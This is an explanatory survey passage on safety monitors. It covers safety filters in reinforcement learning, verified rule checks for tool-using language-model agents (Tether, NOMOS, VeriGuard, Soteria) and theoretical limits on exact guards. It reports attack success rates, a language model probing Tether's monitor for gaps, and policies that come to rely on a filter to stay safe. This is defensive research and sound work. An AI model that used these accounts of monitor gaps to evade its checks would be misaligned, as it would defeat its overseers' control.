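Agents became dependent on the monitor only in some cases, and the outcome varied with the random seed used in training. Penalising the agent whenever the monitor intervened made dependence less likely but did not prevent it. The agents that performed best without a monitor had generally been trained without one and penalised for breaking the safety rules. Hamilton and colleagues recommend this approach if violations during training are acceptable, as in a simulator.

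Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, see little harm in a policy depending on its safety filter if the filter always stays on. They worry more about a policy trained without the filter, because it may keep pushing against the limits and make the vehicle jerk back and forth, or chatter. In their experiments with a small drone, training with the filter improved performance and reduced chattering. The penalty that worked best grew with the square of the filter's correction.

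The safety argument for a runtime monitor is sound as long as the monitor detects the danger. A monitor that depends on learned perception can miss an obstacle even when it is switched on. Suppose it misses one obstacle in 1,000, and the policy would avoid 99 out of 100 by itself. If the failures are independent, the vehicle hits one obstacle in 100,000. If the policy has learned to rely on the monitor for all braking, the vehicle hits one in 1,000.

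*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a safety filter need not limit how well a policy can perform. A perfect filter leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe one with a safe one. The filter therefore never changes the actions of the best safe policy. No filtered policy can do better, because its filtered behaviour is also that of a safe policy. A learning algorithm that finds the best policy in the filtered environment therefore performs as well as the best safe policy.

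The theorem assumes that the filter uses the largest possible safe set and blocks actions only when necessary. Training must start inside that set, the plant and the rewards must not change over time, the rewards must be bounded, and the same filter must stay on after training.

In experiments with a simulated car, Oh and colleagues compared two approximations of a perfect filter. The first, which simulated a learned fallback until the car came to rest, had no violations during training. The second, which used a neural network to estimate whether a state was safe, allowed some violations, but fewer than the unfiltered methods. Policies trained with either filter performed at least as well as those trained without one.

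These results are compatible with the dependence that Hamilton and colleagues found, because the theorem compares policies only with the filter on. The reward depends on the action the car takes, not the one the policy proposes. A policy can therefore count as optimal even if it always proposes full acceleration near a wall and relies on the filter to brake, although the car would crash if the filter's perception missed the wall.

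## Verified policy checks for language-model agents

A language model that books flights or edits files acts through tools, which are functions that other software runs for it. The model proposes a tool call, such as "cancel reservation 123", and a deterministic program allows or refuses the call before it takes effect. This program is a safety monitor, and the files, accounts and mailboxes that the calls change are the plant. In work on such agents, "policy" means the rules the program enforces, not the learned controller.

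The fallback is usually to refuse the call and tell the model why. That is easier than stopping a vehicle, because a file stays as it is while the model tries something else. But a refusal halfway through a task can also do damage. If an agent cancels a customer's old flight and the monitor then refuses the new booking, the customer has no flight.

### Two rules and one stored fact

Suppose an office assistant has to follow two rules:

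1. After reading secret data, it must not send a message outside the company.
2. It may use no tools except `read` and `send`.

The first rule depends on the past, so the program has to store one fact between calls:

```python
secret_read = False

def check(tool, target):
    global secret_read
    if tool == "read":
        if is_secret(target):
            secret_read = True
        return True
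    if tool == "send":
        if secret_read and is_external(target):
            return False
        return True
    return False
```

The program has two states. It starts out "clean" and becomes "exposed" when it allows the assistant to read a secret file. It never returns to "clean". Python evaluates `is_external` only if `secret_read` is true, so there are six paths. One test for each looks like this:

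| Path | State before | Call | Result | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clean | read the salaries | allow | exposed |
| 2 | clean | read the lunch menu | allow | clean |
| 3 | clean | send to a client | allow | clean |
| 4 | exposed | send to a colleague | allow | exposed |
| 5 | exposed | send to a client | refuse | exposed |
| 6 | clean | delete the lunch menu | refuse | clean |

The proof of the first rule uses this invariant: if the program has allowed a call that reads a secret file, `secret_read` is true.

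- Before the first call, the program has allowed nothing, so the invariant holds.
- Suppose it holds before some call. Path 1 sets `secret_read` to true. The other five paths neither read a secret file nor change the variable. The invariant therefore still holds after the call.

Only path 3 can allow an external message, and it requires `secret_read` to be false. The invariant guarantees that the assistant has read no secret file when `secret_read` is false, so the first rule holds for call sequences of any length. The second rule holds because path 6 refuses every other tool. The proof uses the arbitrary-output assumption, which lets the model propose any calls in any order.

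The six tests can miss a bug that the proof catches. Suppose the programmer replaces the inner `if` with `secret_read = is_secret(target)`. All six tests still pass. But if the assistant reads the salaries and then the lunch menu, `secret_read` goes back to false, and the program allows a message to a client. The induction fails for this version because reading an ordinary file can change the variable from true to false.

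The proof assumes that `is_secret` and `is_external` return correct results, that no other code changes `secret_read`, and that every tool call goes through the check. The first rule is also stricter than its purpose requires. Once the assistant has read the salaries, it cannot send a client any message, even one that has nothing to do with salaries.

### Proving rules for arbitrary commands

Coding agents run shell commands, and a single command can start a script that reads and changes many files. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system. The monitor records the command's requests to the operating system and holds back its network traffic. It then infers a list of actions from this record, using eleven kinds of action such as read, copy and upload. If the rules allow every action, the monitor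 keeps the file changes and releases the traffic; otherwise it discards both.

Tether stores a sensitivity label for each file and another for the data the agent has seen. If an agent copies a confidential inventory into a public status report, the report takes on the inventory's label. Tether then refuses a command to upload the report, which it would have allowed before the copy. The inventory's contents never reached the model, so the agent's label doesn't change and the agent can still upload other public files. A single stored fact like `secret_read` might prevent those uploads.

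The rules are written in Lean, a theorem prover that is also a programming language, so the definitions in the proofs are the ones that run. Sistla and colleagues used induction to prove that seven invariants of a 24-rule policy hold for action sequences of any length. One is that an agent that starts without secret data never receives any. A language model helped write the proofs, but nobody has to trust it, because Lean checks every step. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) also uses Lean, but proves an information-flow guarantee for every agent written in its programming language.

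Tether's proofs assume that the list of actions includes everything relevant that the command did. When the list is ambiguous, Tether assumes the worst case. For example, if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first. To test this step, Sistla and colleagues generated random chains of file operations, ran them as real commands, and compared the resulting labels and decisions with the intended ones. They also had a language model try to defeat the monitor. The model's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of the monitor as they fixed the gaps it exposed.

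### Translating a written policy into rules

Companies write their policies in prose, which has to be translated into formal rules before anything can be proved about them. If the translation is wrong, the proof is no more useful than the fully tested monitor with the 50 m threshold. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) measured how often one kind of translation error occurs in *NOMOS*. In their compiler, a language model matches each clause of a policy to a condition from a fixed list and to the tools that the condition should govern. People prepare the list, which has 34 conditions for the three customer-service domains in the study.

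A deterministic program then checks each rule the model proposes. In one case, the model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication. No conversation could have got past the first step. The program removes such tools from the rule. It also rejects conditions that no available tool can satisfy and rules that depend on an argument the tool does not have. These checks only compare lists of names, so they need no solver or prover.

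The program found such defects in 29 of 79 rules proposed for an airline's policy and in 7 of 53 proposed for a retailer's. After it repaired or rejected these, merged duplicates and dropped unstable proposals, 10 rules remained for the airline and 5 for the retailer. A more capable model made some of the same errors. The program checks one rule at a time, so it can miss two rules that each block the tool needed to satisfy the other.

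A rule can also run without errors but misstate the policy. A telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the model produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. NOMOS checks for such errors by replaying the rules over recorded conversations. In successful runs, this rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. Replay is less useful for finding missing rules, because they don't cause any refusals.

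In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a Python function that makes the decision and a contract stating what must be true before and after the function runs. Nagini, a verifier built on the Viper toolkit, which the Lola proofs also use, then proves that the function meets the contract. The proof does not show that the contract matches the written policy, so Miculicich and colleagues say that users must check this themselves. While the agent runs, a language model extracts the function's arguments from the conversation. If it extracts the wrong recipient, the decision can be wrong even though the function meets its contract.

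Comparing two formal translations of a policy can reveal some errors. *MANTRA* (2026) derives two formal descriptions from the same manual and uses an SMT solver to find a sequence of calls on which they conflict. This comparison would miss a mistake that both descriptions share. People can also review the rules directly if there are few enough. *LEANGUARD* (2026) covers 43 customer-service tools with 45 hand-reviewed rules in 583 lines of Lean.

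### Solving for one call or a whole plan

An SMT solver can check each call as the model proposes it. Suppose an agent may transfer at most €1,000 a day, has already sent €800 and proposes to send another €300. The formula

$$x = 300 \ \wedge\ 800 + x \le 1000$$

has no solution, so the monitor refuses the transfer. Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, use a solver in this way, with people guiding the translation of the written policy into formulas. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, require each action to be expressed as a formula, which the solver checks against fixed safety rules.

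The result covers only that call, much as translation validation covers only one compilation. It also assumes that the formula describes the action the software will carry out and that the stored total of €800 is correct. If the solver returns no answer in time, the monitor has to block the call.

Checking calls one at a time does not prevent the cancelled-flight problem. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) therefore verifies a plan before the agent makes any calls. The model writes the plan as a graph, with conditions that determine which call comes next. Dafny, a program verifier, then tries to prove that every call meets its tool's requirements, that the plan cannot get stuck and that every route through it obeys the rules. For example, it rejects a cancellation plan that never checks whether the customer has already flown.

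The model may still depart from the plan, and some plans fail verification, so a monitor also checks each call. In 50 airline tasks, one model committed 12 violations with plan verification alone and none once the monitor was added.

These systems establish different things at different times:

| System | What it establishes | When | What has to be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | The rules maintain the stated invariants for every action sequence | Before deployment | File labels, the inferred actions, the operating system |
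| NOMOS | Each rule can work with the available tools | When compiling the policy, and partly again on loading | The match between clauses and conditions, the code for each condition |
| VeriGuard | The generated code meets its contract | Before deployment | The contract, the model that extracts the arguments |
| Wu and colleagues | One action satisfies the rules | At every action | The rules, the formula for the action, the solver |
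| Soteria | Every route through a plan obeys the rules | Before carrying out the plan | The rules, the descriptions of the tools, the verifier |

### What the evaluations measured

The results below come from different tasks and models, so they do not rank the systems.

| System and test | Harm without the check | Harm with it | Effect on useful work | Delay or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether, recorded coding runs | 344 harmful runs | 0 | Blocked 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs | Tracing slowed the experiments |
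| NOMOS, airline service | 66.3% of changes broke a rule | 2.6% | Task success rose from 39.2% to 47.6% | Microseconds |
| NOMOS, retail service | 30.8% of changes broke a rule | 6.9% | Task success fell from 52.4% to 50.2% | Microseconds |
| NOMOS, banking | 46.5% of attacks succeeded | 0% | Success without attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.8% | Microseconds |
| VeriGuard, four types of attack | 51.9% of attacks succeeded | 0% | Success under attack rose from 42.1% to 63.3% | A language-model call per check |
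| Wu and colleagues, two scenarios | – | 0% of attacks succeeded | No false alarms | 0.44 ms for the solver |
| Soteria, airline service | 11 violations in 50 tasks | 0 | Task success rose from 64% to 88% | Cost per task rose from $0.32 to $0.80 |

The Tether figures count only runs in which the monitor could trace every action. Sistla and colleagues refined the rules using runs from these benchmarks, so the results on new tasks could be worse. On the same runs, a commercial monitor that uses a language model to review commands caught 91.6% of the harmful runs and blocked 9.7% of the harmless ones. When given Tether's rules, it caught 89.2% of the harmful runs and blocked 3.5% of the harmless ones.

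Even a low false-alarm rate matters when harmful runs are rare. If one run in 1,000 is harmful, a monitor that blocks 4.7% of harmless runs will block about 47 of them for each harmful run.

Yu and colleagues counted violations with a separate set of hand-written rules rather than with the compiled rules they were testing. With the gate, the airline agent made a third as many changes but completed more tasks. The statistical evidence for that improvement is stronger when a task has to succeed two to four times in a row than when it has to succeed once. In the retail test, 21 of the 40 remaining violations concerned two clauses that the compiler had not turned into rules.

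The violation rate also depends on how one interprets the policy's requirement that the customer confirm a change before it is made. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the airline agent's violation rate without the gate is 36.8% instead of 66.3%. The loss of useful work varies even more. In one group of office tasks, the gate reduced success by as much as 76 percentage points, because legitimate tasks, like the attacks, often required the agent to act on names or addresses it had found by reading.

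Soteria's count of zero violations is less informative, because He and colleagues counted violations of the same rules the monitor enforced and corrected some of those rules while auditing the results. The improvement in task success is better evidence that the verified plans help. But on a set of longer tasks, the same model completed 30.2% without checks and 18.6% with Soteria, though only 11.6% of the unchecked runs were both successful and free of violations.

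VeriGuard stopped every attack, but this does not show that the formal proof helped. A language model that judged each action directly also stopped every attack, although the agent then completed only 40.2% of its tasks. When VeriGuard's components were added one by one, successful attacks had already fallen to zero before the formal verification step. The response to a violation mattered more. Ending the whole task left no tasks completed, while stopping the offending tool call and asking the agent to replan gave the 63.3% completion rate in the table.

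Wu and colleagues had the narrowest evaluation, with one scenario about financial transfers and one about data leaving a company. The 0.44 ms runtime they report covers only the formal computation.

### When the content is the problem

The office assistant's check allows any message to a colleague, whatever its content. A wrong instruction in such a message could still do harm, and engineers can't list every harmful text in advance. Sistla and colleagues found that detecting the harm required understanding the content in 28.2% of runs on one of Tether's two benchmarks and 22.1% on the other. An example is a harmful edit to a file that the agent is allowed to change.

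The rule language in *Sapien* (2026) allows conditions in ordinary English, which another language model evaluates. The rest of the rule remains deterministic, but the decision is only as reliable as that model's answer.

When the content is a physical quantity, a monitor can check it against physics. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) studies an agent that schedules engine maintenance. A learned predictor estimates from sensor readings how many operating cycles an engine has left, and a language model decides how urgent the work is. Below a fixed cap, an engine's remaining life falls by one with each operating cycle. If the monitor accepted an estimate of 60 cycles ten cycles ago, the new estimate should be about 50. An estimate of 80 would suggest a faulty prediction or tampered data.

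The predictor's ordinary errors also break this pattern, so the monitor needs some tolerance. Arunkumar and colleagues set this tolerance using complete histories of healthy readings from other engines. If those engines are representative, the expected share of false alarms, averaged over engines, is at most the chosen limit, though a particular engine could exceed it. With a limit of 5%, the monitor raised false alarms on 2.7% of untampered readings.

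Without the monitor, an attacker who altered sensor data could trigger unnecessary maintenance on 52.9% of readings from healthy engines and hide a needed repair on 15.1% of readings from failing ones. With the monitor, an attacker who avoided detection could do the first on 4.6% of readings and the second on none. A second check compares the language model's urgency decision with one that a fixed rule derives from the predictor's estimate. Neither check covers the other fields of a work order, and Arunkumar and colleagues report that harmful changes to those fields got through.

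### What no guard can decide

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, November 2026) establishes a general limit on checking outputs. It defines a policy as a set of forbidden strings and a guard as an algorithm that blocks or passes each output. A guard is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. The paper proves that if a model can produce every finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if some algorithm can decide, for every string, whether the policy forbids it.

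An algorithm that decides whether each string complies with the policy would be an exact guard. Conversely, the model could produce any string, so an exact guard must classify every string correctly, which makes it such an algorithm.

For some precise policies, no such algorithm exists. One example is a policy that forbids programs that delete a file. For any program $P$, one can write a new program that simulates $P$ and deletes a file if the simulation finishes. The new program violates the policy exactly when $P$ halts. An exact guard could therefore determine whether any program halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. Every guard for such a policy is wrong about infinitely many strings, and a guard that blocks every forbidden string also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

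A guard that wrongly blocks infinitely many permitted outputs may still do so rarely. Amer and colleagues show that for any fixed distribution of outputs and any error rate above zero, some guard blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks permitted ones at less than that rate. However, no general procedure constructs such guards for an undecidable policy. The theorem does not apply to vague instructions such as "give no harmful advice" until someone defines exactly which strings they forbid.

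Exact checks remain possible in several restricted cases:

- **Outputs of limited length.** There are then finitely many strings, so a complete table of correct decisions exists. For an undecidable policy, no general procedure can produce the table from the length limit, and it might be impractically large. Deployed models have such limits, so the theorem does not rule out an exact guard for a particular one.
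- **Programs that must finish.** If one can compute from a program's text how many steps it could take at most, an isolated run of that length shows whether it tries to delete a file.
- **Actions that a monitor can observe and stop.** The monitor does not have to predict whether a program will ever delete a file. It only has to recognise a deletion when the program attempts one.

A second theorem extends the last case to rules about sequences. An exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which finite sequences of actions are forbidden. The office assistant's first rule meets this condition if the program can tell which files are secret and which recipients are external, because it can then check the rule in a single pass through the list of calls. Monitoring does not help when sending a forbidden text is itself the violation. For example, no monitor can block exactly the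 messages that contain a false statement of arithmetic, because it would have to decide whether each statement is true before the message is sent, which no algorithm can do in general.
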